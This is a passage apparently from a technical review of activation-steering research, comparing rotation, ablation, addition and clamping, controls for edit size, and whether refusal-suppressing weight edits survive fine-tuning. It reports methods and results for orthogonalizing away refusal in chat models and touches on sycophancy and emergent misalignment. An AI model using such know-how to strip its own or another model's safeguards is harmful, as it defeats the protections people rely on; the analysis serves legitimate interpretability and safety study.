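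The earlier formula always preserves the activation's length, because it replaces the in-plane part with another of equal length and leaves the perpendicular remainder unchanged. Their argument that it changes the length is wrong. They correctly prove that the formula usually changes the activation even when the angle is zero, where a rotation should do nothing, but they wrongly infer that the length changes too. For example, an in-plane part of (3, 4) becomes (5, 0), and both vectors have length 5.

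The older formula rotates a vector to the given angle, while the newer one rotates it by that angle from its starting position. The vector (3, 4), for example, starts at 53 degrees. Given an angle of 200 degrees, the older formula puts it at 200 degrees and the newer one at 253.

Dang and Ngo compared the older and newer formulas on three models, using the same layers and angle for both. The newer formula changed the behavior strongly and the older one barely did, so the same angle can produce very different edits under the two formulas. Dang and Ngo attribute the difference to length, but the experiment is not evidence about length, because both formulas preserve it and they had chosen the angle for working best with the newer formula.

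Their results for ordinary ablation suggest the opposite. They tested eight models on short, 100-question versions of five benchmarks. Ablation doesn't preserve length, yet it lowered accuracy by only about one point on average, and its outputs had the least repetition of any method in five of the eight models. Rotation at selected layers kept most benchmark scores even closer to the unedited model's. It also changed the intended behavior more than ablation did, so ablation did little damage partly because its effect was weaker.

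Activation addition did very badly in some of these models, scoring zero on all five benchmarks in Gemma-2-9B. These scores are not strong evidence against addition, because in six of the eight models they are identical to those of the older rotation formula on every benchmark. Two different edits are unlikely to match so exactly, so either the table contains an error or the two settings amounted to the same edit.

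### Side effects at a fixed angle and length

Many activations have the same length and the same angle to r̂, and some of them may be safer than others. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, search for the safest one. They define collateral damage as the average squared change in an activation's projection onto directions other than the target. For an edit that turns x into x', this is

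(x' − x)ᵀ Σ (x' − x)

Σ is a matrix that sets the penalty for moving in each direction. It is estimated from ordinary activations, and the penalty is larger in directions along which those activations usually have large components. If the mean squared projection is 9 along one direction and 1 along another, the penalty for a step of the same size is nine times as large along the first.

The method first rotates the activation straight toward r̂, which would be the safest edit if changes in every direction were equally harmful. Because they aren't, it then moves the activation step by step to a point where the edit does less harm, without changing the activation's length or its angle to r̂.

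The same measure applies to ablation and addition if we leave out the fixed length. Both edits move the activation along r̂, so their values on this measure differ only by the square of the distance. In the original sentiment example, subtraction moved the flat sentences four times as far as ablation did, so its value is 16 times as large. The measure is therefore consistent with the geometric account of the thirteen-model results.

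To check the measure, Nguyen and colleagues varied the steering strength in Qwen2.5-14B for their own method and for activation addition. On all six benchmarks, the correlation between collateral damage and accuracy was stronger than −0.9. This gives the measure only limited support, because stronger steering increases the damage by definition and usually lowers accuracy. Almost any measure of how far an activation moves would therefore correlate with accuracy in this test. A harder test would compare edits of equal size in different directions.

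In a small experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva kept an activation's length and its angle to r̂ fixed and turned the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. On average, this raised perplexity by 22% to 23% and lowered MMLU accuracy by a little over one percentage point. Turning it toward the directions in which activations vary most raised perplexity by 32% to 43%, compared with 15% to 21% for random directions. This is consistent with changes along heavily used directions doing more damage, although there were only two runs for each type of direction.

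The extra search gained little over plain rotation. Averaged over all the strengths that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the accuracy of the two methods differed by at most about 0.3 points in each of four models, and plain rotation was slightly ahead in two of them. The advantage over activation addition was much larger, up to 20% in accuracy at the same steering success. Plain rotation captures most of that advantage, so the careful choice of a landing point can't explain it. The reason might be that rotation keeps the length fixed, or that it adjusts its strength to each activation, which plain addition does not, but the comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

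### Clamping and addition

Clamping sets an activation's projection onto r̂ to a fixed value. It is the "ablation, then addition" edit from the comparison with affine editing. If the fixed value is t, the new length is given by

‖x'‖² = ‖x‖² − (r̂ᵀx)² + t²

Clamping sets an activation's projection onto the direction to a fixed value t, so the original projection no longer contributes to variation in length. Clamping can still lengthen an activation greatly if t is large. Like ablation, it can be repeated at every layer without its effect accumulating.

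*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares clamping with addition for steering vectors that are trained rather than computed from a difference in means. It analyses how training behaves as a model becomes very wide, and defines training as stable if the change that the vector makes to an activation neither explodes nor shrinks to nothing. Clamping has a safeguard against shrinking because it still removes the original component when the added vector is tiny, whereas addition then does almost nothing.

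This result concerns training the vector and does not imply that clamped models write more fluent text. In their tests, Bao and colleagues found "no essential difference" between the two operations, and they recommend addition because it is simpler and takes less computation. The similarity isn't surprising when the added component is large. Suppose two inputs project at 2 and 10. Clamping puts both at 80, while adding 80 puts them at 82 and 90, so the results differ by only 2 and 10, which is small relative to either edit. The two operations should differ more when the edit is weak or the original projections vary widely.

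The choice of tokens had a much larger effect. Bao and colleagues trained some vectors to be added at every token and others to be added at only four tokens of the prompt. On a 100-question version of GSM8K, the unedited Gemma-2-9B scored 93%. Its accuracy fell to 8.6% with the vector at every token and to 68.4% with the vector at four. In Qwen2.5-32B, the corresponding scores were 97%, 6.6% and 78.2%. The gap was much smaller on a short version of MMLU, where Gemma-2-9B scored 54.2% with the vector at every token and 55.4% with it at four, perhaps because the model generates less text for the vector to disrupt when it answers a multiple-choice question.

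## Whether the effect comes from the direction or from the size of the edit

Adding a long enough vector in any direction to a model's activations will change what the model writes. When an edit changes a behavior, researchers therefore check whether an edit of the same size along another direction changes it too. How they match the sizes depends on the operation, because they choose the size of an addition, but the size of an ablation varies with how much of the direction each activation already contains.

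### Steering vectors far longer than the natural change

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether a successful steering vector puts the model into the state it would reach on its own. They had Qwen2.5-7B give the past tense of verbs and Llama-3.1-8B translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt had ten worked examples followed by a new word. For every correct prompt, they made a shuffled version by swapping the answers among the examples, so that "dog" might come with the Spanish for "cat". The steering vector had to make the model do the task on the shuffled prompt.

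They built the vector from attention heads, the parallel units in a layer's attention part. They chose the heads whose outputs did most to restore the task and averaged those outputs over 45 correct prompts. They multiplied the vector by 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama, and added it at the last token of the prompt, at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama. They picked these settings because steering worked well there, so their results concern how steering works when it succeeds, not how often it succeeds.

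The measure was the log probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong answer from the same list. As a reference, the researchers copied the last token's activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled one at the chosen layer and every later layer. The model then preferred the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The measure rose by 4.41 on average in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama, which corresponds to multiplying the odds between the two answers by about 82 and 14. The table gives the gain from each edit as a share of that reference:

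| Edit at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the activation at all remaining layers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Copying the activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector, shortened to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change for that prompt, lengthened | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, lengthened | 0.613 | 0.085 |
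| Steering vector for another task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The natural change is the difference between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts at the chosen layer. Its median length was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The steering vectors had lengths of 210.8 in Qwen and 20.2 in Llama, which is 77 and 26 times the natural length. Shortening them to the natural length removed almost all of their effect, and copying the correct activation at one layer also did almost nothing. So at these layers, the vectors didn't work by recreating the model's normal activation during the task.

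However, the heads that supplied the vectors are all in later layers than the ones where the researchers added them. The last token had therefore probably picked up little about the task by layer 7 or 8, so there may have been little to recreate. Copying the activation at a later layer might work much better. Shih and colleagues limit their conclusion to the layers they tested.

The added vector isn't always much longer than the natural change. In the thirteen-model comparison, the subtracted vector was exactly as long as the gap between the two groups' averages.

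In Llama, the direction clearly mattered. None of the four comparison vectors gained more than 0.085 of the reference, and the random one moved the model toward the wrong answer. In Qwen, three of the four matched or slightly outperformed the steering vector, including one built for a different task, and only the random vector was clearly weaker. If the random vector had been the only control, the effect in Qwen would have looked specific to the task.

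Shih and colleagues conclude that specificity depends on the model, but their two settings also differ in the task. A past tense usually begins like its verb, so for "walk", any edit that made Qwen rely on the new word instead of the misleading examples would favor "walked" over "jumped". An English word usually gives no such hint about its Spanish translation. In Qwen, the vector was also longer relative to the natural change, which may have made its exact direction less important.

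A vector for a rival behavior is therefore a stricter control than a random one. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) applies this control to vectors for different ethical theories. If two vectors have length r and cosine similarity c, the part they share is their average, which has length r√((1 + c)/2). Each vector differs from that average by a part of length r√((1 − c)/2). At c = 0.8, the shared part is 95% as long as either vector and the specific part is 32% as long, so both vectors could have much the same effect through what they share. The control can also make the first vector look more specific than it is, if the rival vector lowers the score for the first behavior through its own content.

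### Adding a vector briefly

Shih and colleagues tested whether a brief early edit is enough by adding the vector at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later one, while keeping whatever the layers in between had computed in response. If the model had converted the edit into an internal state of its own, the effect would remain after the vector was subtracted.

The test used seven vectors per model, drawn from four word tasks. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the vector stayed in until layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen, or 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. Comparison vectors had already begun to affect the answer at earlier layers, so an effect that survives late removal isn't good evidence of a lasting task state.

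A vector added at one layer therefore also affects later layers, because the residual stream carries it forward. In these tests, the effect depended on the vector staying in the stream through most of those layers.

A smaller edit at one layer can be enough if the model stores the relevant information there. In another experiment, the same researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a puzzle, training it to write down the current state after each move. They changed one hidden bit of that state in the activation of a written token, without changing the text. The edit was the difference between the average activations for the two states, restricted to 16 dimensions. In two versions of the puzzle, the model's next step followed the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits in random 16-dimensional subspaces. When they changed the next move, the result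 changed to match.

On the first version of the puzzle, a steering vector built from attention heads produced the intended next state 64% of the time. But it was 2.19 times as large as the matching 16-dimensional edit, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay within that edit's 16 dimensions. It therefore achieved a similar result mostly by changing other parts of the activation.

### Removing a direction that later layers can restore

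Removing a direction at only some layers can fail because later layers write it back. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example from Ouro, a model that passes a text through the same layers several times. Removing a concept's direction during the second loop alone left every previously correct answer correct, because later loops computed the concept again.

In a second model, Huginn, 17 of 28 answers stayed correct whether the removal covered the whole computation or only the last part. An ablation that covers only some layers and changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction. Recovery also depended on how many directions were removed, since the later loops in Ouro could restore a single direction but not ten deleted at once.

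*From Behavior to Mechanism* tested adding and removing the same direction in Llama-3.3-70B. The model asked a clarifying question instead of doing what the user asked on 42 of 100 requests with a mildly unkind or inappropriate premise. The direction was the difference in mean activations between the prompts where it did this and the rest, measured at layer 40 just before the model began its answer. The study computed the direction on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half.

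For the addition, the study scaled the vector to length one and added it at layer 40 at every token, with seven different strengths:

| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were clarifying questions | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

These are large edits. The median activation at that layer was 12.1 units long, so an edit of strength 12 would turn an activation that started perpendicular to the direction by about 45 degrees, which is a cosine similarity of about 0.7. When Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to that level, perplexity rose more than a hundredfold. Surprisingly, the model's text still stayed fluent and on topic at both extremes.

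The sweep didn't include random vectors of the same length for comparison, so it doesn't directly rule out an effect of size. But adding 12 units raised the rate to 86%, while subtracting 12 lowered it to zero. If size alone mattered, both edits would probably have changed the rate in the same way.

Removing the direction at all 80 layers, as described earlier, reduced the number of answers that were clarifying questions from 21 to 9 of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. In the first half, 14 answers stopped being clarifying questions and 2 became clarifying questions. In the second half, 18 answers stopped being clarifying questions and no others became one.

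Of the 9 remaining cases in the first half, 7 were original and 2 were new. In total, 12 of the 44 original cases remained, perhaps because another direction contributes to the behavior or because the study estimated this one imperfectly. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82. If both were estimates of one true direction with unrelated errors, ablating either would leave about 18% of the projection onto the true direction.

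Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 of the 50 answers in the first half and 44 of the 50 in the second, but only 4 answers in the first half and none in the second switched between asking a question and answering. The control edit therefore changed the model's output but largely preserved the behavior. This doesn't show that the control disturbed the model as much as the real edit did, because the model always picked its most likely next token, so a tiny change in the probabilities could change one word and everything after it.

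### Additions at 109 settings

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared additions with several controls on a larger scale, testing four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven behaviors, such as sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Each question offered two answers, only one of which showed the behavior. The score was that answer's probability divided by the combined probability of both answers.

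Each addition had to stay within a limit on lost capability. Raj first chose a layer for each behavior using only behavioral questions, then tried eight strengths at that layer, four in each direction. Each strength was checked on MMLU, the harder set of ARC questions and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. A strength was acceptable if, on every test, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy was at least −1, −3 or −5 percentage points, depending on the limit. Raj chose the acceptable strength with the largest effect and fixed it before testing it on new questions.

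This produced 168 combinations of model, behavior, direction and limit. Some yielded no edit and others yielded duplicates, leaving 109 different edits. Their average gain on new behavioral questions was 12.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 12.5 points on the questions Raj used to choose them.

Edits met the capability limits less consistently. With the 1-point limit, only 9 of 24 edits both had a reliable behavioral effect on new questions and stayed within the limit, compared with 40 of 55 with the 3-point limit and 43 of 56 with the 5-point limit. Some of the failures at 1 point may reflect wide confidence intervals rather than real losses.

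The edits could also harm abilities that Raj hadn't used to choose them. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on 64 GSM8K questions fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%.

Raj compared each of the 109 edits with three kinds of vectors, using 20 of each kind. The first were random vectors of the same length as the real vector. The second were computed from the original examples, but with the labels in each contrasting pair swapped at random. The third were random vectors with their strength adjusted so that their off-target KL divergence was within 10% of the real vector's. Off-target KL divergence measures the shift in next-token predictions on unrelated prompts, here prompts about the other six behaviors.

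| Control | Average gain, range across the four models | Edits that beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | −0.001 to 0.004 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.011 to 0.009 | 79 of 109 |
| Same off-target KL | 0.000 to 0.014 | 92 of 109 |

The near-zero averages are weaker evidence than they look. A random vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so the controls' gains and losses would largely cancel even if each vector had a large effect. The 109 edits also include attempts to strengthen and to weaken each behavior, so a general drift toward one answer would count as a gain for some edits and a loss for others.

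The last column is more informative because it compares the real vector with nearly the strongest of its controls. Raj treats these comparisons as descriptive because each edit has so few controls. If the real vector were no different from 20 random ones, it would still rank first one time in 21. *Refit the Probe* uses 500 random directions for its ablations, which lowers that chance to about 0.2%.

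Results for open-ended answers were less consistent. Another language model rated the answers for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 with no steering and 2.77 with positive steering, as intended. But the rating for invented facts rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. We would expect this if the disturbance made answers less accurate whichever way the vector pointed.

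### Why shuffled and random vectors can still have an effect

In Raj's study, 30 of the 109 edits failed to beat the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled vectors. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) offer a likely explanation in *SteerCheck*. They compared a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' false claims against 320 vectors of each of several kinds, all matched on off-target KL.

About a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one, and the four that had a larger effect than the real vector were all above 0.80. Swapping labels at random only partly cancels the differences between pairs. If those differences have a strong common direction, much of what remains lies along it, and rescaling restores the strength. A shuffled vector that works well may therefore contain much of the direction under test.

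The random vectors had almost no overlap with the real one, yet their average effect was 1.12, or 26.5% of the real vector's 4.23. Random vectors are equally likely to point toward or away from the real one, so this average probably comes mostly from the disturbance itself. Pushing this model's activations in almost any direction seems to have made it less likely to agree with false claims. But the direction also mattered a great deal, since none of the 320 random vectors had as large an effect as the real one, and reversing the real vector gave an effect of −3.90.

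Outperforming random vectors also doesn't show that a vector is the exact direction, because vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real one had 73% of its effect. These figures come from one behavior at one layer of one model. The difference between them and the much smaller averages in Raj's study may be partly due to the cancellation described above.

Even a direction-specific effect may not be the intended one. Luo and colleagues tested two models, each with two scoring methods, on users who were wrong and users who were right. The vector improved the score in all four cases when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right. This suggests that the vector made the model oppose the user instead of correcting mistakes.

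### Choosing a control for each operation

Activation addition moves every activation by the same αv. A random vector of the same length is therefore a suitable control, because it moves each activation just as far and differs only in direction. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies when models decline to answer, length-matched random vectors caused no clear systematic change as their strength increased. This result comes from a single run.

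Ablation always uses a direction of length one, so matching the vector's length controls for nothing. The usual control is to ablate a random direction at the same layers and tokens, which tests whether removing just any direction would change the behavior.

Ablating a random direction usually removes much less than ablating the direction under study. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/d of an activation's squared length. Ablating one from an activation of length 12.1 in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 8,192 dimensions, removes a component of length about 0.13. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned direction accounted for 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance, compared with averages of 0.049% to 0.259% for random directions.

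*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that its random-subspace control has this problem. Projecting out a random subspace during fine-tuning had almost no effect on the model's later misbehavior, but that subspace also held a much smaller share of the activation than the persona subspace did. The comparison therefore can't show whether the persona subspace matters for this behavior in particular or is just one the model uses heavily.

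One solution is to use a control that removes about as much of the activation as the edit being tested. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) breaks activations down into many learned features. Its control removes other features in random order until their combined contribution is about as long as that of the features under study. A control that uses random directions could match the amount by removing more of them. If the direction under study accounts for 2% of the squared length of activations in a 5,000-dimensional stream, removing 100 random directions would take out about as much.

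Another possible control is to ablate a direction that was found by the same procedure but fails an independent check. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of models giving up correct answers, includes this control to test whether the edit disturbs a model generally.

Matching the length or the amount removed still doesn't guarantee equal disturbance, because a model may be more sensitive to some directions than to others. For a small addition of strength c along a unit vector v, Luo and colleagues give the off-target KL divergence as approximately

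κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

F is a matrix that measures how strongly the model's predictions on neutral text respond to movement in each direction. If vᵀFv is 4 for one vector and 1 for another, the first causes four times the divergence at the same strength. Halving the first vector's strength makes the two divergences equal.

A researcher could also use off-target KL to compare addition and ablation on the same scale. They would ablate the direction, measure the divergence on neutral text, and adjust the strength of a subtraction until it caused the same divergence. They would then compare how much each edit changed the behavior. If ablation gave a divergence of 0.05 and full subtraction gave 0.20, then by the formula, subtracting at half strength should roughly match ablation. The formula is only approximate for edits this large, so the researcher would have to check the divergence at that strength.

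Researchers could also use this measure to make a fairer random control for ablation, by removing more random directions until the divergence matched. Both Raj and Luo et al. matched divergence only for additions at a single layer, so their results can't be used to rank the two operations.

The result would depend on the choice of neutral text. Edits that cause equal divergence on that text can still have other side effects, such as the extra harmful responses in the backdoor experiments.

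## What fine-tuning does to an edit stored in the weights

The experiments described so far mostly tested models soon after the edit. But people who download an open model often train it further, and an edit that worked on release may not work afterward. Even if an edit persists through later layers, it may not last through later tokens or further training.

### Persistence across layers and tokens

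A change to the residual stream carries forward until later layers cancel it or, if the edit removed a component, write that component back. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) changed one token's activation at layer 16 and still found a structured response at layer 31. But little of the shift remained at the next token, so the paper recommends repeating the edit throughout generation.

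A runtime edit can keep affecting the current text after its code stops running. For each token, every attention layer in a transformer stores a key, which helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and a value, which holds the information they receive from it. Storing these vectors in a cache avoids recomputing them. If the code edits a token's activation at layer 10, the later layers compute that token's keys and values from the edited activation. These stay in the cache after the edit stops and still affect later tokens. A new conversation starts with an empty cache, so the effect doesn't carry over.

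*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that changes the cached keys and values of a prompt token once and leaves the rest of the generation alone. According to the paper, the effects of ordinary steering can compound over time because each new token is edited and also reads earlier edited tokens.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only one to five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the behavioral effect of steering every token and reduced general ability less. It also influenced how models formatted a final answer after long reasoning.

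This is consistent with the small carry-over to the next token's activation. If an edit changes the first word of an answer, the unedited model will tend to continue from that word. The later effect could therefore come from the cached vectors or from the text itself, and Zhu and Zhu say they can't tell which from their experiments. One test would be to stop the edit, clear the cache and have the unedited model reread the same text. Any effect that remained would come from the words alone.

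The effect can also fade while the edit is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models off topic and found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupted itself with remarks like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject. It explicitly corrected itself in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did so less often.

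### Five edited models before and after training

An edit in the weights needs no extra code when the model runs, so only another change to the weights can undo it. Glass and colleagues tested whether ordinary fine-tuning undoes such edits. They edited five chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, once to suppress refusal and once to shorten answers. To suppress refusal, they used full orthogonalization on the three Llama models and graded orthogonalization, with a separate strength for each layer, on the other two. To shorten answers, they amplified a direction in all five.

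They then trained every parameter of each edited model by one of two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the model generates its own answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Neither dataset was chosen to counteract the edits, but about 0.1% of the 262,144 supervised examples (roughly 260) were refusals.

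They measured the refusal rate on 100 requests that a chat model should decline:

| Model | Unedited | Edited | Edited, then supervised tuning | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
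| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

For brevity, they measured the average length in tokens of answers to 300 broad questions, each with a request for a very brief summary:

| Model | Unedited | Edited | Edited, then supervised tuning | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
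| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

The surviving fraction of an edit's effect is the difference in behavior between the unedited model and the edited model after tuning, divided by the same difference before tuning. A value of 1 means the whole effect survived, and 0 means the behavior returned to where it began. After supervised tuning, the average was 0.31 for refusal and 0.73 for brevity. After RLHF, it was 0.98 for refusal and 1.03 for brevity.

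After supervised tuning, preservation of the refusal edit varied widely across models, from −0.04 in SOLAR to 0.56 in Llama-3-8B. The brevity edit survived completely in the three Llama models and disappeared in SOLAR. Qwen3-14B kept only 0.29 of it, but its answers were short to begin with, so the loss amounts to about ten extra tokens.

Training also changes unedited models, which this measure does not account for. When Glass and colleagues ran the supervised tuning on unedited models, the average refusal rate rose from 0.90 to 0.94, and SOLAR's rose from 0.60 to 0.79. The edited SOLAR ended at 0.62 after tuning, so the edit still had some effect even though its preservation score is slightly negative. On average, the edited models' refusal rate was 0.33 lower than the unedited models' after both were tuned, compared with 0.84 lower before tuning.

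The same comparison makes the brevity edit look a little less durable under RLHF. RLHF alone shortened the unedited models' answers from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens, so the gap between edited and unedited models shrank from 47.1 tokens to 36.5. The study has no such control for brevity after supervised tuning, so it is unclear whether the edit or the training examples made Llama-3.1-8B's answers even shorter than they were right after the edit.

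These results don't support a ranking of the two training methods, as Glass and colleagues warn. The supervised data contained written refusals, whereas RLHF used only the prompts from its dataset and counteracted the edit indirectly, by giving harmful answers low scores. Supervised tuning also used a learning rate ten times as high and ran for 1,024 steps instead of about 420. RLHF with stronger settings might have restored refusal too.

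Their preferred explanation is that an edit's effect degrades when the training data opposes it. This fits the refusal results, but brevity disappeared in SOLAR although the data contained little that directly encouraged long answers. They didn't vary the share of opposing examples, which would have tested the explanation directly.

### Whether training reversed the edit

When refusal came back, the obvious explanation was that training had put the deleted weights back. Glass and colleagues checked this with two measures.

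The recovery ratio compares how strongly the matrices write along r̂ at three stages:

ρ = (‖r̂ᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖r̂ᵀW_edited‖) / (‖r̂ᵀW_original‖ − ‖r̂ᵀW_edited‖)

Each entry of r̂ᵀW measures how strongly one of the block's internal inputs writes along r̂. The ratio is 0 if training leaves that strength unchanged and 1 if it restores the original strength.

The reversal fraction also requires the old pattern to return. Let E be the change that the edit made to the weights, and U the change that training made afterward. Then

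rev = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If training exactly undid the edit, U would be −E and the fraction would be 1.

For example, suppose a block has two internal inputs that originally write 3 and 4 along r̂. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, and orthogonalization changes it to (0, 0). If training then produces (0.3, 0.4), the recovery ratio and the reversal fraction are both 10%. If it produces (−0.4, 0.3) instead, the block again writes along r̂, but in response to a different combination of inputs. The recovery ratio is still 10% because the length is the same, but the reversal fraction is zero because −0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 0.

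Both measures stayed close to zero in all 20 runs (five models, two edits and two training methods). The recovery ratio averaged 0.4%, with a maximum of 1.86%. The reversal fraction averaged 0.09%, with a maximum of 0.79% in SOLAR when supervised tuning followed the refusal edit. The edit therefore remained almost intact in the weights, even where its effect on behavior did not last.

This is less surprising given how little fine-tuning changes the weights. Training changed what the matrices write along the edited direction by 1.2% of the original on average, and by 2.1% for refusal under supervised tuning. Even if all of that 2.1% had moved the weights back toward their original values, it would have undone only about 2% of a full orthogonalization. The change along the edited direction was on average 2.9 times as large as along a random direction, but it was always far too small to reverse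 the edit.

Across the 20 runs, behavioral recovery and the recovery ratio were not significantly correlated (r = 0.23, p = 0.32). Glass and colleagues think this suggests the two are largely independent. But with only 20 runs, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly −0.24 to 0.61, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The low recovery values are better evidence that training did not reverse the edit.

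### How the behavior might come back

Glass and colleagues conclude that the model must have developed other pathways to refusal that don't depend on the deleted direction. If so, removing the same direction again should no longer suppress refusal. They did not test this, and they list the omission as a limitation.

The weight measures are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the model learned to write along the old direction again through a few small changes. Suppose a block has 10,000 internal inputs and each originally writes 1 along r̂, so the vector of these entries has norm 100. Suppose also that only one of these internal inputs differs between trait inputs and neutral ones. Orthogonalization sets all 10,000 entries to zero. If training restores only that one's entry, the recovery ratio is 1% and the reversal fraction is 0.01%, yet the block separates the two groups along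 r̂ exactly as it did before the edit.

This is an extreme case, since the information in a real model is probably spread over many inputs. But it shows that we can't determine from a recovery ratio of 1% whether the direction is in use again. A researcher could check by running trait and neutral inputs through the tuned model and comparing their projections onto r̂. If the gap between the groups is back, the model is using the old direction.

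Applying runtime ablation to the tuned model would be a more direct test. Projecting after every write leaves nothing along r̂, however fine-tuning changed the weights. Refusal would disappear again if its recovery depended on the old direction, and persist if the model was using something else. Keeping the ablation on during training as well would show whether refusal can return when the direction is never available.

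The closest later experiment is in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026). They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B first to write code, then to summarize German text, then to answer science questions. In some runs, they mixed in examples of refusals and helpful answers. After each task, they recomputed the refusal direction and ablated it from the residual stream. When Llama's training included those examples, its refusal largely survived the ablation. Fine-tuning can therefore leave a model with refusal that doesn't depend on the single direction a researcher extracts.

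This makes the alternative pathways more plausible but doesn't show that they explain the earlier result. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado started from unedited models, and refusals made up about 6% of their mixed training data, compared with 0.1% in the earlier experiment. They also took the direction from the same layer each time, so a direction from another layer might have worked better.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model on refusals with varied openings can weaken the effect of ablating a single direction.

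### Runtime edits and further training

Glass and colleagues recommend runtime edits over stored ones where possible, because one can recompute the vector after training. The advice is reasonable, but they followed only edits stored in the weights through training, so their study had no runtime edit to compare.

The need to recompute the vector seems to vary. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction drifted during instruction tuning in all three models it tracked, most of all early in training. By contrast, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* found that the direction in the OLMo models stayed closely aligned from the supervised stage to the final model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) moved steering vectors trained for mathematics between related models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, and they usually kept a meaningful part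 of their benefit. An old vector may therefore still work, but it needs testing on the new model.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, kept a runtime edit active during training. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination while adding the vector for that trait at one layer. The idea is that if the vector already supplies the trait, training doesn't need to write it into the weights. They then removed the vector and tested the models.

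This worked only partly. Without the vector, fine-tuning raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. With the vector at its highest strength, sycophancy ended between 28% and 76%, depending on the model, and hallucination between 70% and 95%. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as the strength changed, and the text stayed coherent. But the hallucination vector changed refusal much more than it changed hallucination, mostly by restoring refusal that the training data had eroded. A temporary edit can have lasting side effects that capability tests don't detect. Each setting had only one training run, and the study didn't compare the vector with a stored edit.

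Fine-tuning on a steered model's outputs can also train the effect of a runtime edit into the weights. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) used a steering vector to shorten Qwen3-8B's reasoning on mathematics problems, then fine-tuned a copy of the model on the shortest correct solutions the steered model had written. Without the vector, the copy used 33% fewer tokens on a mixed set of new problems but lost 0.85 points of accuracy. A copy trained on the unsteered model's shortest correct solutions used only 0.2% fewer tokens, so the saving came from the steering.

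*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that when a student model was trained on number sequences written by a steered model, its activations shifted in a direction similar to the steering vector. The similarity exceeded 0.5 for every trait with low-rank training and 0.3 with full fine-tuning. In these cases the effect of the edit lasted longer than the edit itself, the reverse of what happened to refusal in the orthogonalized models.

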